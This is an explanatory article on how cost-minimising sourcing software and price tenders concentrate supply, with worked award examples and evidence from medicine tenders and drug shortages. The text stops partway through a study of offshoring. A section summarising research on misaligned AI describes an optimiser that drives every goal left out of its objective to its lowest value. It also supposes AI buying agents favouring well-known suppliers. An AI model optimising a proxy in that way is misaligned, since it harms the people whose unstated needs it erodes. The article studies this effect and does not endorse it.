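# Cost-minimising sourcing algorithms and supply chain fragility

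## What is a sourcing algorithm, and what makes a supply chain fragile?

A sourcing algorithm is software that decides how much an organisation buys from each supplier, or recommends this to a human buyer. Large companies and some public bodies use such software to buy goods and services such as packaging, chemicals, freight and school meals. The buyer collects bids from suppliers and gives the software an objective function, which is a quantity to minimise or maximise, and constraints, which are rules that every acceptable result must satisfy. The objective is usually to minimise cost.

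A supply chain is the series of firms that turn raw materials into a delivered product. It is fragile if a small or local disruption, such as a fire at one plant, makes supply fall sharply. Shortages of medical goods and computer chips during the COVID-19 pandemic led many firms to rethink how they buy, and raised the question of whether years of choosing suppliers on cost had left buyers with too few suppliers.

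### From request to delivery

Suppose a food company needs cardboard boxes at ten factories. The encyclopedia *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of such a purchase. The company starts with its records of what it paid for boxes, to whom, and for which factory. It then specifies the quality it wants and the number of boxes, which it usually bases on a forecast of its sales.

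Next it chooses a strategy for boxes as a category. Many buyers use a scheme that Kraljic published in 1983, which sorts purchases by their effect on profit and by supply risk (how many suppliers exist, and how easily the buyer could store or replace the good). Its advice for "leverage" items, which matter a lot for profit and have many suppliers, is to use competitive bidding. Its advice for "bottleneck" items, which matter less for profit but come from few suppliers, is to secure supply and diversify.

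So the textbook recommends competition on price mainly where the buyer has plenty of alternatives. Petropoulos and colleagues also report the criticism that such schemes give a static view of the item being bought. If several years of hard bidding drive suppliers out of the market, a leverage item can become a bottleneck item while the purchasing department still classifies it as leverage.

Boxes have many suppliers, so the company invites bids. A tender is a formal invitation to bid, decided by published criteria. Any supplier may answer an open tender, while a closed tender is by invitation only. The company often checks which suppliers are financially sound before comparing their offers. It may also run a reverse auction, in which suppliers bid the price down. Some auctions take a single sealed offer from each supplier. Others run over several rounds, with feedback in between, so that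 suppliers can improve their bids.

The company then awards the purchase, dividing it among the suppliers that bid. It can choose the lowest price, add up weighted scores for price, quality and delivery, or estimate the "total cost of ownership", which adds the indirect costs before, during and after the purchase to the price. Software has the most influence at this step because there can be too many possible awards for a purchasing department to compare by hand. If 20 suppliers bid for all ten factories and each factory needs one supplier, there are about ten trillion possible awards, even without discounts for winning several factories together.

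After the award, the company signs contracts that fix prices and terms, and its factories send purchase orders with quantities and dates. Deliveries, invoices and payments follow. Software also handles much of this, but the award has already determined which suppliers can receive the orders.

### Sourcing software since the 1990s

Most of this software is based on combinatorial auctions, in which a supplier can offer a price for a combination of items. A haulier that carries goods from Berlin to Hamburg would rather not drive back empty, so it may offer a lower price if it wins both directions. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, trace large companies' use of these auctions to buy transport back to 1992. Walmart, Ford and Kmart were among the early users. Starting in 2000, the food company Mars used the auctions to buy sugar and in-store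 display boxes.

Two specialist software firms started that same year. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded CombineNet in the United States. In Sweden, Trade Extensions grew out of research at Uppsala on electricity markets. CombineNet's best-known customer was Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Sandholm, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble*, reported that the company had sourced over $3 billion this way in the two and a half years to March 2005, with $294.8 million (9.6 per cent) in "recommended savings". The term seems to refer to savings in the awards the software proposed, which may differ from what Procter & Gamble actually saved.

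*Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency* (Sandholm, 2008) reports that CombineNet had run over 500 auctions, covering more than $40 billion of purchases and, by CombineNet's own count, saving over $5 billion. Such figures come mostly from vendors and their customers, and they are not very firm. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues reported in 2022 that Chile's school-meal auctions, which feed about 2.5 million children, saved $40 million a year. Their *Online Appendix B* (2024) puts the savings at about $100 million, on the same annual spending of roughly $500 million. Savings on price do not show how many suppliers were still in business some years later.

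Coupa, an American seller of purchasing software, bought Trade Extensions and promised customers that the product would "reduce supply chain risk" as well as raise profit margins (Coupa, 2017). *Applying Mathematical Optimization to Sourcing* (Andersson, 2026), a set of February 2026 lecture slides by a computer scientist retired from Uppsala University and Coupa, reports that buyers source a few billion dollars of goods and services through the system every week, or more than $100 billion a year. Single projects often run to several hundred million dollars, and the largest was around $8 billion. Most of the clients are large multinational companies.

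Andersson's slides define the sourcing problem as minimising cost, given the items, the bids, and the constraints of suppliers and buyer. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues write that the more typical objective in strategic sourcing is a measure of total value to the buyer, which includes supplier risk. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in practice a buyer who cares about something other than price usually adjusts the bids (adding a penalty for poor quality, say) or adds a constraint, and the software then finds the cheapest award that remains. Any concern besides price that the buyer leaves out of the adjustments and constraints has no effect on the award.

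The constraints therefore deserve as much attention as the objective. Andersson lists some typical ones:

- a ceiling of 50 on the number of winning suppliers overall
- a ceiling of ten winning suppliers for any one factory
- a quarter of the business, at most, for suppliers new to the buyer
- no award worth more than 5 per cent of a supplier's turnover.

Limits on the number of winners tend to reduce the number of suppliers, and the limit on newcomers protects existing ones. Only the turnover rule is likely to spread the business more widely. In one of Andersson's examples, the software has spread a purchase across suppliers and the buyer complains of "Too many suppliers", presumably because every extra supplier brings contracts and administration. The proposed remedies are a minimum of two million euros for each winner or a maximum of three winners.

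Buyers can also use these tools to spread purchases across more suppliers. Mars, Motorola and CombineNet's customers set minimum as well as maximum numbers of winners, and Chile caps the number of meals and districts that one bidder can supply. CombineNet's software also let buyers change a rule, rerun the calculation and see how much more they would pay to reduce long-term risk. The number of winners varies widely. When the Danish road administration used Trade Extensions' technology in 2013 to buy snow removal in 97 areas, 51 suppliers won contracts. In a Swedish auction for cleaning services in 2007, a single bidder won all 42 contracts with one combined offer, at an estimated saving of 6 per cent.

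### Tiers, stocks and common shocks

A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer in the supply chain. Tier-one suppliers sell to the buyer, and tier-two suppliers sell to tier one, so the maker of the food company's boxes is in tier one and the paper mill that supplies it is in tier two. Single sourcing means buying an item from one supplier, and multiple sourcing means buying it from several. A split award divides the purchase of one item between two or more suppliers.

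Supplier tiers and single sourcing spread for reasons that had little to do with software. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Western manufacturers saw Japan's success and copied its methods, including just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them and stocks stay small. This required close coordination, so manufacturers reorganised their suppliers into tiers, kept fewer of them and gave each one more work. Small stocks save money and storage space, but they leave little time to react when deliveries end, since a factory with two days of parts stops on the third day.

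*Resilience versus robustness in global value chains* (Miroudot, 2020) distinguishes robustness, the ability to keep operating during a disruption, from resilience, the ability to return to normal within an acceptable time afterwards. Which of these a buyer needs depends on the product. The University of Auckland's *Resilience and robustness in the supply chain* suggests measuring robustness by the share of demand still served during the disruption, and resilience by the time to recovery. However, Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that resilience has no agreed definition.

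The distinction between keeping supply going and recovering quickly matters because the same sourcing decision can help one and harm the other. Having several suppliers in different places makes supply more robust, since the others can continue when one stops. But Miroudot, an economist at the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), cites evidence that firms with more diversified suppliers recover more slowly, while long relationships are associated with faster recovery. A supplier that expects to keep a customer has more reason to invest in resuming production. A carmaker may be able to tolerate a short stop followed by a quick restart, but a hospital that has run out of a medicine cannot, so Miroudot argues that robustness is the priority for key medical supplies.

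Thailand made 43 per cent of the world's hard disk drives in 2011, when floods entered the factories of the market leader, Western Digital, and some of Toshiba's. A computer maker that had bought from both firms to reduce its risk could still lose deliveries from both. An event that stops several suppliers at once is called a common shock. Toshiba could move some production to the Philippines. Western Digital regained its lead within six months, and in 2017 it closed a factory in Malaysia and concentrated production in Thailand even further. The company evidently accepted a supply that was resilient but not robust.

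Buyers and regulators need a way to measure how far supply depends on a few firms, that is, supplier concentration. The most common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With three suppliers at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The index is close to zero with many small suppliers and reaches 10,000 with only one. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index rises when shares become more unequal, even if the number of suppliers stays the same. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024), in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, generally considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. That threshold is for judging mergers in whole markets. A single buyer's HHI easily exceeds it, since even five equal suppliers give 2,000.

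The index also depends on which tier of the supply chain is measured. Suppose the three suppliers with the HHI of 3,800 all buy a coating from the same chemical plant. The HHI one tier up is then 10,000. If each supplier bought from a different plant, and each plant had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, the chance of all three suppliers losing their coating supply in the same year would be one in 8,000. With one shared plant that has the same 5 per cent chance of stopping, it is one in 20.

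Japanese carmakers discovered a similar problem after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. They had diversified their suppliers in the first two tiers and assumed that the chain spread out like the roots of a tree, according to a 2012 trade journal account quoted by Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi in *Multi-Sourcing and Miscoordination in Supply Chain Networks*. But the chain was "more diamond shaped", because rival suppliers used the same subsuppliers. A buyer often cannot correct this directly. In the model of *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multitier Supply Networks*, the manufacturer cannot dictate which tier-two firms its suppliers use and can only influence them through contract terms. When its suppliers share tier-two firms, the manufacturer's best strategy relies less on extra stock and additional tier-one suppliers, and more on that indirect influence. A sourcing algorithm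 given only tier-one bids would count three suppliers in such a chain without detecting that they share subsuppliers.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about sourcing algorithms and shortages often conflate three claims. The most general is that when buyers keep choosing the cheapest offer, supply becomes concentrated in fewer suppliers, plants or countries. This claim is about the rule for choosing, so it could also be true of an official picking the lowest bid from paper envelopes. Most of the field evidence, including most of the evidence from medicines, bears on this claim.

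Whether optimising software strengthens the effect is a separate question. The software can find savings from large combined offers that a person would miss, as in the Swedish cleaning auction, and it applies a cap on the number of winners without exception. But it also makes it practical to manage 51 snow-removal firms. Settling the question would require comparing buyers who use the software with similar buyers who award on price without it. High concentration in an industry where many firms use sourcing software is weak evidence that the software strengthens the effect, because manufacturers were already cutting their supplier lists for just-in-time production.

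The final claim is that AI agents increase concentration further. An AI buying agent is a system built on a language model that chooses suppliers, negotiates or places orders with little human input. Vendors are moving towards such systems, and Forrester's *Coupa's Inspire 2026 Unveils A Strategy And Acquisition Spree* describes Coupa's plans as centred on "autonomous spend" management. An agent could favour well-known suppliers because of what its model learned in training, even without instructions about cost. Evidence about lowest-price tenders cannot show whether that happens.

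## Why does choosing on price leave a buyer with few suppliers?

A buyer that minimises cost buys as much as it can from the cheapest supplier before buying from the next cheapest. If the cheapest supplier can fill the whole order, the others get nothing. Volume discounts and the cost of managing each supplier also favour using fewer suppliers, and buyers often add rules that further reduce the number of winning suppliers.

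### The award as a minimisation problem

Suppose n suppliers bid for one item. The software finds the quantities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ + F × W

An acceptable award must satisfy these constraints:

- q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = D
- 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Kᵢ for every supplier i
- any further rules that the buyer sets.

Here pᵢ is supplier i's price per unit, and qᵢ is the number of units it wins. W is the number of winning suppliers, and F is what the buyer pays to manage each one (contracts, audits, invoices). D is the number of units the buyer needs, and Kᵢ is the most that supplier i can deliver. If the tender covers many items, the software adds up the same terms across all items.

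Suppose a buyer needs 100 units. Supplier A charges $10.00 per unit, B charges $10.40 and C charges $10.90. Each could deliver all 100, and the buyer spends $20 managing each supplier it uses. Splitting the order equally between A and B costs $500 + $520 + $40 = $1,060. Each unit moved from B to A saves 40 cents. Moving all 50 of B's units saves $20, and the buyer also saves the $20 for managing B, so the total falls to $1,020.

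The size of the price gap does not affect this result. If B had asked $10.01, A would still have won all 100 units. A human buyer might treat two such bids as equal and split the order between them, but the calculation has no term that rewards splitting it.

Only a capacity limit or a rule stops the shift towards A. If A could deliver just 60 units, B would supply the other 40 and C would still get nothing. The number of winners depends on how much the cheapest suppliers can deliver relative to the order, so a market with a few very large plants will tend to have few winners.

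The management cost also puts small suppliers at a disadvantage. If A could deliver only 40 units, using A alongside B would save $16 on price but add $20 in management costs. The buyer would purchase everything from B, although A's unit price is lower.

### Discounts and package bids

Now suppose A has enough capacity again and offers 5 per cent off if it wins the whole volume. The table shows what four possible awards cost.

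| Award | No discount | A offers 5% off for all 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| A 100 | $1,020.00 | $970.00 |
| A 99, B 1 | $1,040.40 | $1,040.40 |
| A 60, B 40 | $1,056.00 | $1,056.00 |
| A 50, B 50 | $1,060.00 | $1,060.00 |

Buying a single unit from B adds $20.40 to the bill if A offers no discount, but $70.40 if it does, because the buyer loses A's discount on the other 99 units. With the discount in place, B would have to charge less than $8.60 per unit to win half the order, but could win all of it at any price below $9.50, so the suppliers end up competing for the whole order.

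Such discounts often reflect real savings. *Combinatorial and Quantity-Discount Procurement Auctions Benefit Mars, Incorporated and Its Suppliers*, by Hohner, Rich and colleagues (2003), gives the example of a printer that can produce two sizes of packaging without changing its inks. But a supplier could also offer a discount to keep a rival out, and the software would treat the two offers alike.

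Package bids, the all-or-nothing offers that combinatorial auctions allow, can also lead to a single winner, as in the Swedish cleaning auction, but they don't always. In an example from Hohner and colleagues, four suppliers bid for three kinds of display box. One offers all three for $300. Two others each offer a package of two kinds for $125, and together they cover everything for $250, with some boxes to spare. This is the cheapest combination of bids, so the auction has two winners.

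Package bids are also fairly rare in industrial sourcing. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that when Mars allowed them in its auctions, they typically made up less than 5 per cent of bids. When discount schedules or similar conditions were available, more than 80 per cent of bids used them. Volume discounts are probably the more important cause of concentration for large companies.

Minimising cost can also produce many winners when capacity is limited and different suppliers are cheapest for different lots. In a test auction that Hohner and colleagues generated at random, the cheapest award used 13 suppliers, and costs rose if the buyer required more or fewer. (The article's counts of suppliers and lots are slightly inconsistent, so the exact number is doubtful.) Bids from fewer than five suppliers could not cover demand.

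Real purchases at Mars were closer to the A, B, C example. The company's existing groups of suppliers were often larger than the cheapest award would have needed, and buyers often set the software to keep the number of suppliers the same or nearly the same. Mars saved more when buyers were willing to change that number or to move large amounts of business. This is some of the most direct evidence that minimising cost would have concentrated a real company's purchases, although Hohner and colleagues do not report how many suppliers Mars dropped.

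### Rules that buyers add

The constraints that Andersson lists as typical are easy to add to the award problem. A maximum of three winners is W ≤ 3, and the 25 per cent cap on new suppliers limits their combined quantity to 0.25 × D.

The cap on new suppliers can prevent a newcomer from winning any business, even when it makes the lowest bid. If A is new to the buyer in the example, it can win at most 25 of the 100 units. Buying those units from A would save $10 on price but cost $20 to manage, so the software would give all 100 units to B.

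Some buyers pay more to have fewer suppliers. In another of Andersson's examples, two hauliers bid for seven routes and the buyer allows only one winner. Supreme Transport is cheaper than Mediocre Transport on six routes, but only one firm, apparently Mediocre, bids for the seventh, a small route worth 50,000. Mediocre therefore wins all seven routes for 9.65 million. Without the one-winner rule, choosing on price would have split the routes between the two firms for 8.25 million.

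Mars capped the number of winning suppliers to limit administration, since one employee could be responsible for up to 50 supplier relationships. It also set minimum quantities to avoid uneconomic orders, such as those for less than a full truckload. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that Direct Line, a British insurer, met its explicit goals for supplier consolidation when it used optimisation software to buy roadside assistance in 2012.

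The same software can also spread orders across more suppliers. Mars set a minimum number of winners so that it would not depend too heavily on a few suppliers, and it also capped the quantity for each one. The two rules work best together. In the A, B, C example, requiring at least two winners without a cap gives A 99 units and B one, and B would hardly keep a production line ready for one unit. Adding a cap of 60 units per supplier raises B's share to 40 and brings the total cost to $1,056. If A offers its discount, that is $86 (about 9 per cent) more than the cheapest award. Whether a second supplier is worth $86 depends on how likely A is to fail, which this calculation leaves out.

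CombineNet's software let buyers see such prices before they decided, through reruns that Sandholm calls "what-if analysis". Palacios-Huerta and colleagues write that buyers applied at least one rule of their own in essentially all auctions on this software, often alongside such comparisons. But the buyer still has to supply a measure of risk and ask for the comparison, and a purchasing department judged on savings has little reason to do so.

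### What reverse auctions did to suppliers

After losing one tender, B still has its factory and can bid again next year. The buyer ends up with fewer suppliers only if the losers close, switch to other products or stop bidding. Researchers looked for such effects around 2000, when online reverse auctions spread through American industry. General Electric alone planned to put $12 billion of contracts up for online bids in 2001 and expected to save more than $600 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Potential Pitfalls of E-Auctions*.

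The same article reports a warning from Sandy Jap, a marketing researcher at Emory University, that the auctions could hurt a buyer's long-term performance by spreading distrust among its suppliers. Results from six auctions held at about that time by a large buyer in the car industry support part of her warning. Suppliers became much more suspicious that the buyer was acting in bad faith after auctions in which they could see each other's bids. After sealed-bid auctions, their suspicion rose only slightly, and they became more willing to invest in serving the buyer. These attitudes were measured about a week after bidding, so they don't show whether any supplier later left.

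Surveys of suppliers gave less favourable results. In *Aerospace parts suppliers' reaction to online reverse auctions*, Emiliani and Stec (2004) found less cooperative relationships and "retaliatory pricing", meaning that suppliers charge more when they get the chance. Buyers also sometimes moved work back to the original supplier. Emiliani and Stec (2005), in *Wood pallet suppliers' reaction to online reverse auctions*, found the same in a very different industry. A shortage gives suppliers a chance to retaliate, so damaged relationships could make the shortage worse for the buyer even if the number of suppliers has not changed.

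The evidence that auctions reduced the number of suppliers is much weaker. The papers collected by Emiliani (2024), a former manager and a critic of reverse auctions, include a case study of a large aerospace company that cut its machining suppliers from 80 to 50 over eight years. But it made these cuts before 1996, and large aerospace companies began using online reverse auctions in earnest only around 1998. During those eight years, the company's managers asked for fewer suppliers, orders fell by half, and layoffs removed about 75 per cent of the buyers, leaving each remaining buyer to handle about 1,000 different parts. In the award problem, this presumably corresponds to a much higher cost of managing each supplier.

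Emiliani writes that auctions initially replaced the usual three quotes with bids from tens of suppliers. The firms that ran the auctions often earned a fee based on the savings identified at the close of bidding, which gave them a reason to recommend more low-cost bidders. Prices were typically 10 to 30 per cent below what the buyer had paid before. However, buyers' actual savings were on average at least 50 per cent smaller, partly because new suppliers often failed to meet requirements for price, quality or delivery. Some or all of the work then returned to the previous supplier after 6 to 18 months.

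Emiliani also followed a group of hundreds of small and mid-sized aerospace suppliers in Connecticut. He thought auctions could break up such a group, but found that they had not done so in about five years of use. By 2005 he was reporting a "shrinking pool of suppliers willing to bid", without giving numbers. Some suppliers refused to enter more than one or two auctions, and some buyers had moved to private networks open only to suppliers they had already approved. Both changes reduce the number of bids a buyer receives, even if no supplier has closed.

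Researchers on both sides have an interest in the result. Emiliani favours long-term cooperation with suppliers, and he and Stec surveyed firms whose margins the auctions had squeezed. Hohner and colleagues worked for Mars and for IBM, which built the Mars auction system. They report that suppliers generally liked the system, partly because many of them won business in each auction. An auction with many winners plausibly does less damage than one with a single winner, but neither group compared buyers that used auctions with similar buyers that did not. The studies give moderate support to the claim that open price auctions harm relationships, but very little to the claim that they reduced the number of suppliers. Repeated tenders for medicines provide better evidence on supplier numbers.

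### Objectives that leave something out

*Realizing savings from online reverse auctions* (Emiliani and Stec, 2002) blames the use of these auctions on "local optimization", in which managers improve one part of a business and neglect the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a more general form of this problem, in which a person cares about several things and a machine pursues only some of them.

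The model describes the state of the world with L attributes, and the person wants more of each. The machine's objective covers only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at the lowest value it can take. The proof resembles the shift of units from B to A. If an omitted attribute were above its lowest value, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that is in its objective, so the state would not be final.

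This may be harmless if the floor is high. Under the second theorem, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start if two conditions hold. The floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough, and the set of possible states that reach any given level of value must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough.

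A simplified version of their example shows how the loss develops. Let x be savings and y be spare capacity among suppliers, with x² + y² at most 100, and let the buyer value the sum x + y. At the start x is 0 and y is 10, so the value is 10. As the software increases savings, the value rises to about 14.1, where x and y are equal, then falls back to 10 when spare capacity reaches zero. If spare capacity counts double, the value starts at 20, peaks at about 22.4 and ends at 10. In both cases cost-cutting helps at first, which would encourage a buyer to continue.

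Sourcing fits some of these assumptions. Spare capacity and second suppliers cost money, so a price-only objective tends to remove them. Savings also become harder to find as prices approach suppliers' costs, and such diminishing returns make the compactness condition plausible.

The assumption that every omitted attribute competes with the objective for resources fits less well. The cheapest supplier may also be the most reliable, in which case minimising cost doesn't harm reliability. The Mars test auction also awarded business to 13 suppliers, far more than the minimum. Whether the condition about the floor holds depends on the product. A late delivery of cardboard boxes costs a food company a limited amount, but the harm from running out of an essential medicine can easily outweigh years of savings.

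The theorems hold for any method of optimisation, with or without software. So the model supports the claim that choosing on price concentrates supply, at least where its assumptions hold. It provides little evidence on whether software makes this worse, except that a better optimiser may reach the harmful end state sooner.

One response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works on limiting optimisation when the objective is flawed. In sourcing, this could cost little, because according to Hohner and colleagues an award within 1 per cent of the lowest cost can divide the business in a drastically different way. Mars insisted on the exact minimum because a supplier that lost its share through an approximation would find the auction unfair. A buyer could instead announce in advance that it will choose whichever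 award within 1 per cent of the minimum spreads the business most widely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is for the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant while it optimises the rest. A minimum number of winners and a cap on each supplier do roughly this. However, the buyer must know which attributes to protect, and rules about direct suppliers do not protect a buyer whose suppliers depend on the same factory one tier up.

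Alternatively, the person can update the objective at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at the time. Buyers can do this when they repeat their tenders, every year or every few years. But the guarantee in the model holds only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. The person must also be able to observe the current state, and a buyer that sees only bids may not notice a supplier's decline until it stops bidding. The model also assumes that an attribute can rise again as soon as the objective favours it, but a supplier that has closed its factory and dismissed its workers cannot return in time for the next tender, even if the buyer changes the rules.

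## What happened when medicines and infant formula were bought on price?

Medicines and infant formula provide the most direct evidence on buying by price, because public buyers publish their rules and repeat the same tenders for years. Most of it concerns generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Regulators treat all approved versions of a generic as interchangeable, so buyers have little besides price to tell them apart.

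### Did price tenders reduce the number of suppliers?

South Africa's national government buys medicines for the whole public health system through tenders held every two to three years. The cheapest bid for an item usually gets 90 of 100 points, and other bids lose points in proportion to how much more they cost. The remaining 10 points depend on the bidder's score for black economic empowerment, which reflects who owns and manages the company. Wouters, Sandberg and colleagues analysed 8,701 contracts from 2003 to 2016 in *The impact of pharmaceutical tendering on prices and market concentration*.

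Prices fell by about 40 per cent or more in most categories of medicine. The number of winning companies also fell, for example from 49 to 32 for tablets and other solid medicines and from 25 to 13 for cancer drugs. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, still generally stayed below 2,500 for the tenders, which was then the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, five of the twelve categories exceeded that threshold in most years. Wouters and colleagues conclude that most tenders stayed competitive and that the lower prices may last.

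That conclusion depends on measuring concentration across whole categories. A patient who needs one particular drug is not helped by other companies supplying different drugs in the same category. Over the 14 years, the government split the award for only 413 of 7,645 items. One company won the entire contract for each of the other items, about 95 per cent of the total, giving each an HHI of 10,000. Wouters and colleagues acknowledge that their category figures may hide such differences.

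The government evidently saw some risk in relying on a single winner. From 2011 it split about 36 awards a year, compared with 24 a year before then, mainly when bids were close, volumes were large, the drug was important for public health or the top bidder had performed badly.

The evidence is less clear on whether the tenders drove companies out of the market. The number of winners may have fallen partly because the government also bought fewer different products in almost every category. Registering a new medicine could take up to three years, which kept possible bidders away. Wouters and colleagues did not compare these medicines with similar ones that the government bought in another way, and two of the four researchers worked for the health ministry that uses these tenders.

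The market for HIV drugs became less concentrated (the HHI fell from 2,701 to 2,054) even though prices fell by 85 per cent. The value of these tenders more than doubled, and a growing market can support several makers. The market for contraceptives became more concentrated, with the HHI rising from 1,439 to 2,676. Wouters and colleagues suggest that this is because the risk of cross-contamination prevents a plant that makes contraceptives from making other products. A company that loses the tender must often close its plant and so cannot bid next time.

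Germany has used price competition on a large scale since 2007, when it began requiring pharmacists in most cases to dispense the product of whichever company has a rebate contract with the patient's insurer. Pro Generika, the association of German generics makers, blames price pressure for a loss of suppliers. It reported in 2022 that liquid paracetamol, which is mostly for children, had gone from eleven suppliers to one main supplier in twelve years. But Pro Generika wants higher prices and chose this example. Caps on what insurers reimburse also held down the price of liquid paracetamol.

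International data do not show a general loss of suppliers in Germany. *Drug shortages in focus* (Gaudette, 2025) compares 13 countries by how often only one company supplies an off-patent drug. Gaudette works for Canada's medicine price regulator but presents the figures in a personal capacity.

| Country | One supplier only, 2010 | One supplier only, 2022 | One supplier with over half of sales, 2010 | One supplier with over half of sales, 2022 |
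|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Netherlands | 40% | 36% | 76% | 79% |
| Sweden | 56% | 43% | 87% | 72% |
| Belgium | 66% | 61% | 93% | 93% |
| United States | 43% | 32% | 81% | 66% |
| Median of 13 countries | 56% | 51% | 88% | 84% |

Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden all use tenders or similar price competitions for medicines sold in pharmacies, and all three have fewer single-supplier drugs than the median country. Belgium, which tried such tenders in 2007 and dropped them a year later after one winner could not deliver, has far more single-supplier drugs. This does not prove that tenders are harmless. Germany is Europe's largest medicine market, so it would attract more manufacturers anyway, and its insurers, of which there are about a hundred, sign separate contracts, so a company that loses one can still win another.

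Companies that lose a tender in a small country with a single buyer have no such second chance. In Hungary, single-winner tenders for pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug, brought very low prices for the first few years. Other makers then withdrew from the Hungarian market. The remaining company had repeated trouble keeping up supply, and years later it raised the price. Critics of price tenders predict this sequence, but this case covers only one drug in one country.

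New Zealand is also small, and its medicine-buying agency, Pharmac, supports sole supply. In a statement that Wouters and colleagues quote, Pharmac calls the link between sole-supply contracts and stock problems a "myth" and says that New Zealand has fewer supply issues than most countries because of how it manages supply. Pharmac is defending its own policy, and the statement includes no figures. Still, a buyer who monitors stocks closely could plausibly make sole supply work better than one who awards the contract and waits.

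Market size matters in the United States as well. Frank, McGuire and Nason (2021) followed 77 drugs that lost patent protection between 2010 and 2013. Large markets for tablets and capsules attracted many makers. Smaller markets and injectable drugs attracted fewer, and more of those makers later left. Frank and colleagues did not estimate what caused this, though they note that buyers had become more concentrated over the same years.

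Single-winner tenders concentrate the supply of each item by design. They may also push companies out of the market permanently, but the evidence for this comes from individual cases and is strongest where the market is small or the plant cannot make anything else.

### How many medicines are short?

The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) counted 227 active drug shortages in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 (AJMC, 2026). The count had risen for three quarters in a row but was still well below its peak of 323 in early 2024. *New drug shortages hit 20-year low* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that ASHP found 89 new shortages in 2025, the fewest since 2006.

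The total stays high because old shortages persist. The average active shortage has lasted more than five years, according to a report by United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines (cited by Spann, writing for the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy).

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, counts far fewer shortages than ASHP. Duke-Margolis' *Chronic Drug Shortages* (2026) reports that the FDA counted 98 in December 2024, of which 69 per cent were injectables. ASHP had counted 277 three months earlier. The FDA lists a drug when the whole market cannot meet demand, while ASHP lists one as soon as supply problems change how pharmacists prepare or dispense it.

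Canadian shortage rates depend heavily on whether products or active ingredients are counted. In 2019/20, 32 per cent of off-patent products with several suppliers were short at least once, compared with 22 per cent of those with a single supplier. This is weak evidence that having more suppliers makes shortages more likely, because the figures count each company's product separately and a patient can often take another company's version. In Gaudette's data, around 16 per cent of products were short on a typical day in early 2020, but only about 2 per cent of active ingredients were, counting an ingredient as short when products making up at least 90 per cent of its sales were short.

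Suppose three companies make a drug and each is short 16 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. At least one will be short about 41 per cent of the time, but all three will be short together only 0.4 per cent of the time. A fourth such company would make it more likely that at least one is short and less likely that all are. In a study of whole markets in Canada, those with a single generic maker had about twice the odds of a shortage (an odds ratio of 1.99). If other markets had a 10 per cent chance of a shortage, single-maker markets would have about an 18 per cent chance.

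Gaudette does not explain why an individual product is short more often when it has competitors, but two reasons seem likely. Competition lowers the price, so each maker has less to spend on avoiding interruptions, and a maker with rivals does less harm to patients when it stops supplying. Several suppliers can therefore protect patients even if each one becomes less reliable, as long as they do not all fail together.

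### How American hospitals buy injectables

Injectable generics include saline bags and many cancer drugs, anaesthetics and antibiotics. Nearly all American hospitals buy drugs through group purchasing organisations, which combine their demand and negotiate prices for them. Wosińska (2025), an economist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the US Senate that the three largest organisations represent hospitals with over 80 per cent of beds.

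These groups choose suppliers largely through online reverse auctions. Contracts typically fix the price for one or two years and may include a penalty for failing to deliver, but the groups seldom enforce it. Insurers usually pay a hospital the same amount whichever version of a drug it uses, so the hospital can improve its margin by buying a cheaper version but not by buying a more reliable one.

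Galdin (2024), in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, studied how this system affected supply. The main obstacle was that companies treat the location of their plants as a trade secret, and even the FDA often cannot tell which plant makes which drug. Galdin identified the plants for 1,220 injectable drugs by combining confidential FDA records of plant addresses, customs records of drug shipments, and the University of Utah's history of drug shortages. The data run from the early 2000s to 2019 and show when a drug was short, but not how many doses were missing.

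Production of the drugs that ran short had moved abroad more than production of the others. The foreign share of makers rose from 23 per cent in 2004 to 67 per cent in 2019 for drugs with at least one shortage, and from about 5 to 28 per cent for drugs that never ran short. But companies may have moved production of drugs that already had problems, such as falling margins, so this difference alone is weak evidence that moving abroad caused the shortages.

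Galdin therefore matched each drug that moved abroad with drugs that were still made in America and were similar in price, age, number of makers, medical use and how patients take them. After the move, offshored drugs were about 13 per cent more likely to be in shortage than their matches (the paper also gives 12 per cent), and their shortages lasted about 125 days longer.

Matching cannot account for differences that the data do not record, so Galdin also used an instrumental variable. This is a factor that influences whether a drug's production moves abroad but should not otherwise affect American shortages. As people in countries such as India and China age and gain health insurance, they need more of certain drugs, and makers tend to build plants near large markets. Galdin predicted this growth in demand from each country's population and used only the part of offshoring that this predicted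 growth explains.

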